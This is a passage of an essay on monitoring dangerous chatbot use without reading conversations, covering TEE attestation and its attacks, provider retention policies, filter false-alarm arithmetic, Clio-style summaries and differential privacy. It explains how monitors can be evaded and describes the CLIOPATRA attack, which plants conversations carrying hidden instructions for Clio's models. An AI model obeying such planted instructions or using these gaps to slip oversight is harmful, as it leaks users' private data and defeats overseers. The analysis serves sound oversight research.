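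A company might prove only a sample of its answers. It would commit to its full log, and an overseer would then choose entries at random and demand proof that the filter ran on each. If the company skipped the filter for a fraction p of conversations, n random checks would all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, 300 checks would all miss it about 5% of the time, however many conversations there are. At 83 minutes per proof, 300 proofs would take one machine about seventeen days, which a large company could easily manage. But if the company skipped the filter for one conversation in a million, the overseer would need about three million checks for the same confidence. Sampling can therefore show that a filter is in general use, but it is nearly useless against a company that exempts a few customers or leaves their conversations out of the log.

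Zero-knowledge proofs are a more natural fit for smaller claims. Gloria Z suggests that users could prove their age to a chatbot with a zero-knowledge proof based on a check by an outside identity service. Such a proof concerns one date rather than billions of weights, so it should take very little computation by comparison. The chatbot company would learn that the user is old enough without learning who they are.

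Attestation is much closer to practical use for whole conversations. However, companies design their software for speed and would have to give up some of it to make the software easy to verify. Still, Gloria Z reads the research as favouring TEEs over purely mathematical methods of keeping conversations private, such as fully homomorphic encryption, which processes data without decrypting it.

### What an outsider still has to trust

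Attestation reduces the need to trust the company that runs the server, but it requires trusting others, mainly the chip maker. Anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can get the maker to certify a false one, can sign a report with any measurement they like, without having the chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA control the certificates for most of the relevant hardware. A person who wants to keep his medical questions from a chatbot company may be happy to trust Intel, but a government that suspects a rival of secretly training a dangerous model will be less willing to trust a chip maker based in the rival's country.

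The measurement also has to include everything that affects how the software behaves. Suppose the chatbot program checks a settings file to decide whether to turn on its filter, and the measurement doesn't cover that file. The company can then switch the filter off without changing the measurement. The security firm Trail of Bits concentrated on such omissions when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system. Gloria Z thinks these omissions may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, because a cheat can exploit them without breaking any cryptography.

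An outsider also has to know that the machine-readable file a chip loads is a faithful translation of the source code people read. The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which anyone who translates the same source code gets exactly the same file. Many programs can't yet be built this way because details of the particular computer end up in the file. Companies can instead use an outside service such as GitHub Actions, which builds the program and signs a statement of where it came from, but the outsider then has to trust that service too.

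The last item is the building that houses the machines. TEE designers mainly wanted to stop hostile software, and they relied on guards, cameras and locked cages to stop people from tampering with the hardware. That is reasonable when a hospital rents space from a cloud company with no interest in its records, but less reassuring when the party under suspicion owns the building. Someone watching the network may also be able to link a request to a person from the timing and size of encrypted messages, without touching a chip.

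### Attacks published in 2026

Researchers broke both TEEs and attested connections in 2026. In April, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed that a malicious cloud host could read protected memory on AMD's server processors and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. In September, another group defeated both Intel's and AMD's protections with an attack that requires control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led work showing that an attacker could divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the user noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental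 flaw* lists WhatsApp's private AI system among those affected.

AMD has issued firmware patches for three generations of processors against the attack disclosed in April. The patches protect users only on machines that have them, so an outsider has to reject reports from machines with older firmware. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, is adding formal verification, a mathematical check of a protocol's design, for attested connections.

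How much the September attack matters depends on whom a user is trying to keep out. It matters little to a cloud customer worried about other customers or hackers abroad, who have no physical access to the server. But a user who wants protection from the company that owns the servers is exposed, because that company does have physical access. The equal-effectiveness condition should therefore apply to a particular adversary, since an attested filter could replace a readable archive in one setting and be too weak in another.

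The long list of attacks doesn't show that the approach is hopeless. Gloria Z argues that complicated systems always have bugs, and that closed designs slow down the researchers who look for them. That is fair, but an overseer choosing a monitoring system this year is limited to existing chips.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in ..." Better chip design alone wouldn't solve this problem. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms designed to withstand both ordinary computers and the quantum computers still in development.

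The NSA was particularly concerned about hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and code that a chip's other protections depend on. It warned that their algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime" (quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026), so buyers who neglect this now may later have to replace the hardware.

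On the same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the national cyber director's office and CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies found that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to this cryptography. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* describes the agencies as unable to agree, but also quotes security executive Steve Povolny, who thinks the two statements address different questions. The joint statement is about what attackers can do today, while the NSA's own warning also covers adversaries who collect encrypted messages now, hoping to read them years later. His explanation is plausible, since the NSA signed both statements.

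The public knows little about the discoveries themselves. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the finding new and valid, but wouldn't name the affected algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He also saw no immediate threat, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

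The discovery is separate from four papers that Anthropic published two days before the NSA's announcement. One of the papers describes how a future quantum computer might attack two of the new post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of this family of algorithms. The NSA still recommends both standards.

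The tools in this section differ in how vulnerable they are to quantum computers. Commitments look the safest because they need only a hash function. The NSA's list of approved algorithms still includes SHA-384 and SHA-512, which belong to the same family as SHA-256 but produce longer outputs, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. Some zero-knowledge proofs also rely only on hash functions, while others use older mathematics that a large quantum computer could break.

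Attestation is at greater risk because it depends on signatures. Someone who learned to forge the signatures of a certain type of chip could invent a report for any software, just as if they had stolen the maker's keys. If the signature algorithm is fixed in the hardware, no update would help, and the operator would have to buy new chips. There is also a risk to privacy, since anyone who records an encrypted conversation with a TEE today might be able to read it in ten years.

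The NSA advises operators to prepare before any of this happens. Its checklist, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, prioritizes quantum-resistant roots of trust and includes planning to replace equipment already in use. New systems should also have enough memory and processing power to adopt different algorithms later. That last item looks sensible given Anthropic's papers, which concern the replacement algorithms rather than the ones being replaced. Operators must then re-sign their software and firmware with the new algorithms, as iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes. Operators should isolate and monitor systems that can't be fixed immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

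The advice is aimed mainly at national security systems, so a chatbot company doesn't have to follow it. A presidential order from June 2026 calls for a faster nationwide move to the new algorithms. It sets deadlines of 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, for federal agencies' most valuable systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Some companies are moving faster. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 because of what it called new information, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN.

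### Repairs and remaining limits

Engineers know how to fix most of these faults. They can patch firmware, extend a measurement to include a settings file it leaves out, and put post-quantum signatures in the next generation of chips. Reproducible builds take more effort, and some hardware protections would make chips slower, but neither requires a new idea. Companies also have a commercial reason to do part of this work, because customers pay for private AI services. Gloria Z doubts that this gives companies enough reason to defend against the strongest adversaries. A company gains little by protecting its chat service from a government that controls the building and has influence over the chip maker.

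The largest remaining limit is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. Anyone with the skill can read open-source software and rebuild it, but nobody outside the maker can do the same with a finished chip. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the chip encrypts its memory as described or that it has no backdoor. A government could send inspectors to the factory, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors.

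Open designs for security components would help because anyone can examine them. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish such designs, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it, and manufacturing is still largely hidden from view.

The maker's keys would remain a problem even if the design were open, because whoever creates or certifies them could still forge reports. Several independent parties could share that role, so that none could cheat alone. Another approach is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences in its material, so the maker has no key to install or copy. Gloria Z describes both as possible defences but still calls trust in the chip makers' keys the biggest open question.

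## Can dangerous use of AI be caught without reading everyone's conversations?

Large AI companies already use software to do most of the searching for dangerous conversations. They differ in how long they keep the text and who can open it later. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed these policies for their most capable models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation.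 OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It keeps the criteria flexible because a user may pose such a risk without mentioning a target, a method and a date, so much depends on the reviewers' judgement.

Police can also approach the company first. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), they get user data through valid legal process, or if OpenAI believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

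When businesses connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their content out of those logs. OpenAI's filters still check each exchange but cannot compare it with earlier ones.

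Anthropic decided in 2026 that this was too little for its strongest models. Its *Covered Models* lists six models, all from the Fable and Mythos series, whose prompts and answers are kept for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic then deletes them unless a safety investigation or a legal duty prevents it. Automated systems assess the stored text. JetStream, a security vendor, says a limited group of approved reviewers can read material flagged for serious harm. Customers who have zero retention can still use it with older Claude models.

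### The dispute over zero retention

Anthropic expected its data retention rule to be unpopular, but in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". OpenAI agrees that such attacks are a danger, and the separate requests may not look alarming on their own. For example, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

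OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting dangerous use. The customer either stores the conversations on infrastructure it controls or leaves them with OpenAI, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. If they find one, OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of the activity but don't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversations if it wants to appeal.

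A day after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas said the company had been working on similar technology with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Anthropic calls its version Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and is introducing it in phases from autumn 2026. Until it arrives, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Retention for 30 days remains the default, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change.

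The change weakens part of Anthropic's original case. Keeping conversations for a while may still be essential, but if the new safeguards work, Anthropic itself doesn't have to hold them. To meet the equal-effectiveness condition, automated monitoring in the customer's storage would still have to catch as many attacks as monitoring in Anthropic's. A fair test would run both on the same staged attacks.

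OpenAI also has a more intrusive option. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks from a particular customer, it can notify that customer in writing and then retain and read the content its classifiers flag. Like the German "quick freeze", this may come too late to capture earlier conversations. As a separate exception, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review and reporting, even under zero retention.

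Private Safety Processing is for businesses. Axios reports that people with Free, Go, Plus or Pro accounts keep their existing settings. Businesses probably got the less intrusive system first because large customers could threaten to leave. The technique seems to suit individuals as well as companies, except that individuals are less likely to run a server to store the logs.

### A filter inside the TEE

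A TEE could do for individuals what customer-controlled storage does for businesses. Gloria Z outlines such a system, and with a few details added it would work like this:

1. The company publishes the code of its chat service, including the filter. The user's app checks the attestation before sending anything.
2. The TEE decrypts the conversation, and the filter checks every prompt and answer there. Staff can't see either.
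3. If the filter finds nothing, the TEE deletes the text when the session ends.
4. If it finds something, the service refuses to answer and sends the flagged passage to a second TEE, where a slower and more careful model examines it under its own privacy rules.
5. A human reviewer sees only the passages that the second model also considers dangerous, without the account name. The published rules state when the reviewer may ask for more of the conversation or for the name.
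6. An outside auditor reads the code and requests attestations from the company's servers. The auditor never needs a user's conversation.

For a single conversation, this should catch as much as an ordinary filter, because the same filter can be run on the same words. The only differences are where the filter runs and who sees its results. The auditor still has to rule out a second machine running without the filter, and the attacks on TEEs described earlier also apply.

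The fourth and fifth steps largely determine how intrusive the system is. A company that set its filter to flag any mention of disease would send thousands of medical conversations to reviewers, and its attestation would still be valid. Publishing the filter's rules would at least let users see how broad they are.

### The private services already on offer

WhatsApp comes closest to the first three steps. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for talking to its AI model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The chats disappear when the user leaves. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* noted that Meta still described the mode as rolling out over the coming months.

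*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains how Meta moderates conversations it can't read. Meta trains the model to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers in the trusted execution environment (TEE) can trigger a refusal even if the model would have answered. The service can temporarily block users who keep trying to get around the safeguards. The refusal leaves the TEE encrypted, so Meta doesn't learn that it happened. The amount of data passing between the system's parts might still reveal a classifier's decision to someone watching the network. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025, last updated October 2026) says that Meta designed the system to hide that too.

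WhatsApp's service can therefore refuse to answer a dangerous question, such as how to culture a pathogen, but nobody at Meta will find out who asked it, and the user can take it to another chatbot.

| Service | What the company learns from a flag | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts | The flagged exchange and its context | Ban the user, investigate, notify the police |
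| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The type and severity of the activity | Take action against the customer, who may share the text to appeal |
| WhatsApp's Incognito Chat | Nothing, unless the user reports the chat | Rely on automatic refusals and temporary blocks |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, has essentially the same design as Meta's. It is unclear whether Apple's service or Google's has a comparable misuse filter. Being confidential doesn't imply that a service has one, because a trusted execution environment protects an unfiltered model just as well.

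The services also have to hide who is asking. Apple and Meta send requests through outside companies that can see the sender's address but can't read the message. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that Apple's two relay companies, Fastly and Cloudflare, could still collude with Apple to identify a user. Trail of Bits found a flaw in Meta's version that could have let a malicious server recognise users by giving each one a different encryption key. Apple avoids this by listing its keys in a public log, while users' phones fetch Meta's keys from an outside company.

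Some critics think none of this belongs in private messaging. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asks that AI features never lower the security of encrypted chats, and that AI built into a device read them only if the user opts in. That leaves open whether a trusted execution environment (TEE) lowers security. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages*, published by Tech Policy Press, concludes that it does, because a TEE can't match the strict guarantees of end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, the blogger dkg calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and would rather run the AI on the user's own device.

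These objections are strong for conversations that no company could read before, but weaker against using a TEE for an ordinary chatbot, whose operator can already read everything. Christakis and Swire similarly distinguish a chatbot inside an encrypted messenger, which is covered by the messenger's promises, from a standalone one, where the company has made no such promise.

### Checking age or identity without linking it to a conversation

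A provider may want to keep children out, or stop one person from opening a thousand accounts. If it asks for a passport, it can attach a name to everything the user types. Cryptographers can avoid this by having one organisation check the passport and another run the chatbot, with a token that connects neither's records to the other's:

1. The user shows a passport to an identity service, which confirms that she is over 18.
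2. Her phone picks a long random number, disguises it mathematically and sends only the disguised version. The identity service signs it without learning the number.
3. Her phone removes the disguise. The signature is still valid, but it now belongs to a number the identity service has never seen.
4. She gives the number and signature to the chatbot company, which checks them with the identity service's public key and accepts the number only once.

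The chatbot company learns that a visitor is over 18. The company and the identity service can't match the number to a passport, even by comparing records. A zero-knowledge proof based on the signed birth date on a digital identity card can do the same. Gloria Z notes that an auditor can then check, without connecting anyone's identity to their data, that a service enforces its access rules.

The identity service could defeat this method by signing each person's token with a different key, because the key would then identify the person. Meta faces the same problem with the anonymous credentials that show a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app. Meta explains that, to prevent this, users' phones check those credentials with keys that a third party distributes. Timing also matters, because a token is barely anonymous if the identity service issued only one that morning.

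Single-use tokens also make it hard to ban anyone, because a banned user can come back with a fresh token. One remedy is to give each person a permanent pseudonym at each service, different from the ones they have elsewhere. The company can then ban a pseudonym without knowing the person's name, and software can look for patterns across that person's conversations. But this links all of the person's conversations to each other, so if they mention their name in one, none of them are anonymous anymore.

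### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare, so even a good filter mostly flags innocent people. As an illustration, suppose a service has 100 million users, and 200 of them make a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. Suppose also that the filter detects 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Users | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 200 | 90% | 180 |
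| Everyone else | 99,999,800 | 0.1% | about 100,000 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | | about 100,180 |

Only 180 of about 100,180 flags are real, or 0.18%. If the company passed every flag to the police, it would report about 556 innocent people for each one who posed a danger. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about two in a million.

Human review is feasible at this scale, but expensive. At ten minutes per flag, it would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a month's work for a hundred people. Reviewers would also read the private conversations of 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong. These people might include nurses, novelists, toxicology students and people with dark thoughts but no plans to act on them.

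The workload depends heavily on whether the company counts users or conversations. If the 0.1% applied to conversations, and each user had 30 a month, the filter would raise about three million false alarms a month.

A second filter helps a great deal. Suppose it keeps 95% of the real cases flagged by the first filter and 1% of the false ones. Reviewers would then receive 171 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, which they could check in about 195 hours. Almost 15% of the flags would be real. The two filters together would miss 29 of the 200 attempts, compared with 20 for the first filter alone. These figures assume that the two filters make different mistakes. If both mistook crime fiction for planning, for example, adding the second would help much less.

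The same arithmetic applies to a readable archive, because the software that searches it also raises false alarms. The archive would also expose the other 99.9 million users' conversations to anyone who could get access to it. It could reduce errors by giving reviewers more context about a flagged user, but a TEE could also supply that context if it kept encrypted conversations for a while.

### The case for readable logs

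Supporters of readable logs can argue that dangerous people will plan their requests to evade filters. Someone might split a request across several conversations and accounts and leave weeks between the questions. OpenAI warns of people who coordinate across accounts, repeatedly probe its safeguards or present threats as routine research. An investigator who later discovers one of the accounts could search an archive for the others. Incognito Chat deletes its context after every session and hides the user's identity, so it can't connect the accounts.

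Private Safety Processing shows that software can look for such patterns without showing staff the text, so pattern detection alone doesn't justify readable logs. Detection does require someone to keep the conversations and have a way to tell which ones belong together. A TEE service could store them encrypted for 30 days, with keys available only to the attested filter, and link them by pseudonym. That would be more intrusive than Incognito Chat but less intrusive than a readable archive. An attacker who used several people's identities or several companies' chatbots would still be hard to detect. A readable archive at one company wouldn't contain the attacker's conversations with other companies' chatbots either.

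Investigation after an attack is a harder problem for private services. Police may want to know who else was involved, and Christakis and Swire expect that companies that can't read conversations will refer fewer users to them. They mention the Tumbler Ridge case of February 2026, in which OpenAI controversially failed to make a referral. Plaintiffs filed wrongful-death suits against the company in April. The case shows why conversations can matter to the police, but also that a company able to read them may still not send a warning.

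Christakis and Swire reply that police have many other sources, including location records, device metadata, facial recognition and cloud backups. That is persuasive for most crimes, but these sources may help less when someone planned alone and a chatbot conversation was the main record of what he had learned. A company could partly address this by preserving flagged conversations for a limited time, encrypted with a key that can be used only with a court order, but it couldn't recover conversations that hadn't been flagged.

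A company that can't read its chatbot's answers also can't examine what went wrong when one of them hurts somebody. Lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew, so a company may prefer not to know. Christakis and Swire suggest holding it responsible for its design decisions instead, such as what its classifiers flag and which requests its model refuses. A court could examine those decisions without reading anyone's conversations.

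The last argument is that filters need real data to improve. Engineers study failed cases to find new tricks and to stop flagging harmless chats, and Christakis and Swire accept that this will be slower and less precise without access to conversations. They expect Meta to use public and synthetic data, and chats that users choose to report. Reports are a poor source here because a user who has just obtained instructions for a weapon won't report the chat. Outside testers can fill part of the gap by sending the service a thousand staged attempts from ordinary accounts and counting how many get through. This would measure detection without exposing any real user's chats, but only for the tricks the testers thought of.

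Running such a system also brings practical difficulties. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who thinks privacy technology can also improve safety, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. Updates may be the most difficult. Each change to the filter changes its fingerprint, so an auditor has to review it again, but a newly discovered trick may need blocking the same day. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz still thinks Meta was right to accept that human review would become harder.

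That seems a fair judgement for a feature people use to ask about their health or their debts, but it is less obviously fair for a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon. A design that can raise an alarm seems better for such a model than one that can only refuse, and limited signals or narrow human review would raise the alarm without a readable archive.

### Models that no provider can watch

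All these measures depend on the company that runs the model, and some companies may not want to take part. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the Signal messenger, has launched Confer, an AI assistant that runs open-source models inside a TEE and keeps conversations unreadable to its operator and the police (Goodin, 2026, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*). A law could require services like this to include an attested filter, which outsiders could verify the same way users check their privacy. The law would be hard to enforce against an operator in another country.

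Someone with suitable hardware can run a freely downloadable model at home, delete the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing. No provider sees the conversation, so neither a readable archive nor a private filter can catch dangerous use.

This makes provider monitoring less valuable without making it less intrusive. If half of the 200 dangerous users in the example switched to a model run at home, the filter would catch 90 of them instead of 180, but it would still flag about 100,000 innocent people. The most careful users would probably switch first, and they are the users supporters of readable logs want an archive for.

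How much monitoring prevents depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the best models that companies keep on their own servers. If a downloadable model can give the same dangerous help, monitoring the company's model prevents little, but if only the company's model can, someone who wants that help has to use a service where a filter might catch them. Anthropic's policy fits this reasoning because it requires 30 days of retention only for models the company considers a substantial step up in capability and leaves its other models under the old terms.

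## How much can totals and summaries tell an overseer?

A regulator can find out whether more people asked chatbots about pathogens this year than last by comparing two totals, without reading anyone's conversations. Aggregate reporting gives an overseer totals, rates or summaries instead of individual records. The figures can describe a service's users or the company itself, for example how much of its research it has automated. Either way, the company usually does the counting, so the overseer has to decide how far to trust it.

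### How Clio summarises conversations

The best-documented system for users' conversations is Anthropic's Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
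3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still gives someone away.

An analyst might see what share of conversations were about cancer immunology research, but not who took part or what they said. The team estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

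To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful topics, which matter most to a safety overseer. To test privacy, the team had a model rate how closely text from 5,000 real conversations could identify a person or small group. It judged that about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, as did 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The model had rated 98% of a set of test examples correctly, but its failure to find leaks is weaker evidence of privacy than a determined attacker's failure would be.

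Anthropic has also used Clio to catch people breaking its rules. Clio found a large group of near-identical requests for search-engine keywords, spread over many accounts, and Anthropic banned the network behind them. None of the conversations had looked like a violation on its own. But for safety work Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The bans are therefore evidence of what a more intrusive version of Clio can do than the one that produces the published summaries.

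A less intrusive use of summaries is to check the filters described in the previous section. Tamkin and colleagues compared the filters' flags with a separate model's ratings for each group of conversations. The filters kept flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. An overseer could ask for a table of these comparisons without seeing any of the conversations.

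### The 2026 pilot

In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies with the tool. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

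The pilot also showed how summaries can mislead. Claude answers the researcher's question for every conversation, so a badly worded question produces false categories, and nobody can read the conversations to catch the mistake. Some questions that worked when the researchers tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, failed on conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a fault in almost any conversation if asked to name one. Ordinary legal guidance, for example, can be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". The appendix therefore advises against using categories generated from Claude's answers to measure how common a harm is, and recommends categories fixed in advance instead. It also recommends including an explicit "nothing notable" option when a question asks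 about problems.

Anthropic's staff also reviewed every group before sharing it. They altered or removed less than 5% of them in each study, including descriptions of how users had got around the company's safeguards. That is sensible for public data, but a regulator would probably want those descriptions and would need a confidential version.

### Extracting one person's illness from a summary

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that exploits Clio's minimum group size. Suppose Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations. An attacker who knows a woman's age and one of her symptoms plants 49 conversations that resemble hers and contain hidden instructions for Clio's models to repeat the illness she mentioned. Clio keeps the group only if her conversation joins the 49, and the group's description may then name her illness.

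The team attacked a copy of Clio on its own computers, using artificial medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the illness in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess based on the known facts. An attacker who answered only when a description named an illness identified it for 17% of the targets and was never wrong. With 100,000 conversations in the mix, that share fell to 2%, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. These runs left out Clio's final privacy check, which the team tested separately and found unreliable.

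Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, because it announces only afterwards which period a study covers, and it samples conversations at random. If a study sampled 1% of all conversations, an attacker would have to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample, and the woman's conversation would have a 1% chance of being included. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, but they worked only from the published data and did not plant conversations. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The danger to an ordinary user looks small for now, but it depends on how much effort an attacker will make.

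### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets a mathematical limit on how much one person can change a published result. A method M satisfies it with privacy parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means more privacy.

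Suppose 412 users of a chatbot asked how to culture bacteria last month, and the company counts each user once. Before publishing the count, the company adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which makes small errors common and large ones rare. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. The company might publish 415, and the figure is still useful because the error will be less than 6 about 95% of the time. But someone who sees 415 can't tell whether the true count was 412 or 411, because that result is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely under one count as under the other.

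The limit holds whatever an attacker already knows and however many conversations he plants. With noise added to the group sizes, 49 and 50 would look much the same. But the company has to restrict how often it publishes. If it published the same count with fresh noise every day for a hundred days, anyone could average the results and remove most of the noise. The privacy parameters add up, so two releases at 0.5 together give the same privacy guarantee as one at 1.

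Tamkin and colleagues didn't use differential privacy for Clio because it is difficult to apply to descriptions in ordinary language. *Urania* (2025) presents the first system that summarises chatbot conversations with differential privacy. Like Clio, the system groups similar conversations, but it builds its summaries from keywords that several conversations share. A word that only one person used should therefore not appear, which protects privacy but makes anything unusual harder to find.

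### Why totals can't catch a single attacker

A method that hides every individual also hides the one individual who is trying to build a weapon. Suppose the company publishes a noisy count of confirmed weapon attempts each month with ε = 0.5, and a regulator investigates whenever the count is unusually high. The regulator will tolerate a false alarm in 1% of months when nothing happened. The threshold is then about 7.8, and the chance of an alarm depends on how many people made an attempt:

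| People who made an attempt | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

A better analysis of the published count wouldn't make a single attempt much easier to detect, because the definition caps the chance of detection at 1.65%. The company could raise ε until one attempt stood out, but one innocent person's question about an illness would then also stand out in any count that used the same setting. Even if an alarm were correct, the regulator couldn't tell from it whom to stop.

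Clio has a similar limit, though not one expressed as a formula. Tamkin and colleagues write that it isn't useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". Under the equal-effectiveness condition, aggregate reporting therefore can't replace a filter that flags individual conversations if the aim is to stop an attack. An overseer who wants to learn whether misuse is growing, which countries it comes from or whether a new law has reduced it can use aggregate reports instead of a readable archive.

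Even for tracking trends, the company should report the cases its reviewers have confirmed rather than everything the filter flags. In the earlier example of 100 million users, a filter caught 180 serious attempts and raised about 100,000 false alarms. If the false alarms are independent of each other, their number will vary by about 300 from month to month by chance alone. The regulator could not distinguish a rise from 180 to 270 real cases from that variation, which is much larger than the privacy noise.

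### Figures about companies

Summaries about a company mostly put trade secrets at risk, not users' privacy. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want AI companies to disclose more on topics including the science behind their progress, how far they have automated their research, and their safety incidents, most of which the law does not require. They would keep disclosure of the technical figures voluntary and have Congress require transparency about risk management and incidents.

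Some states have passed laws requiring incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also allow 72 hours, and would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. California's yearly summary may show a trend, but if the number of incidents is low, the public won't know whether companies had few incidents or failed to notice some.

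Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. In September 2026 the company put the share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. That rise is alarming if it is accurate, and no count of incidents would reveal it. But Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and it told outside researchers that Claude's judgements depend heavily on the wording of the question. An auditor could have people rate a random sample of the same tasks and compare the results.

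### Perplexity as a speed limit

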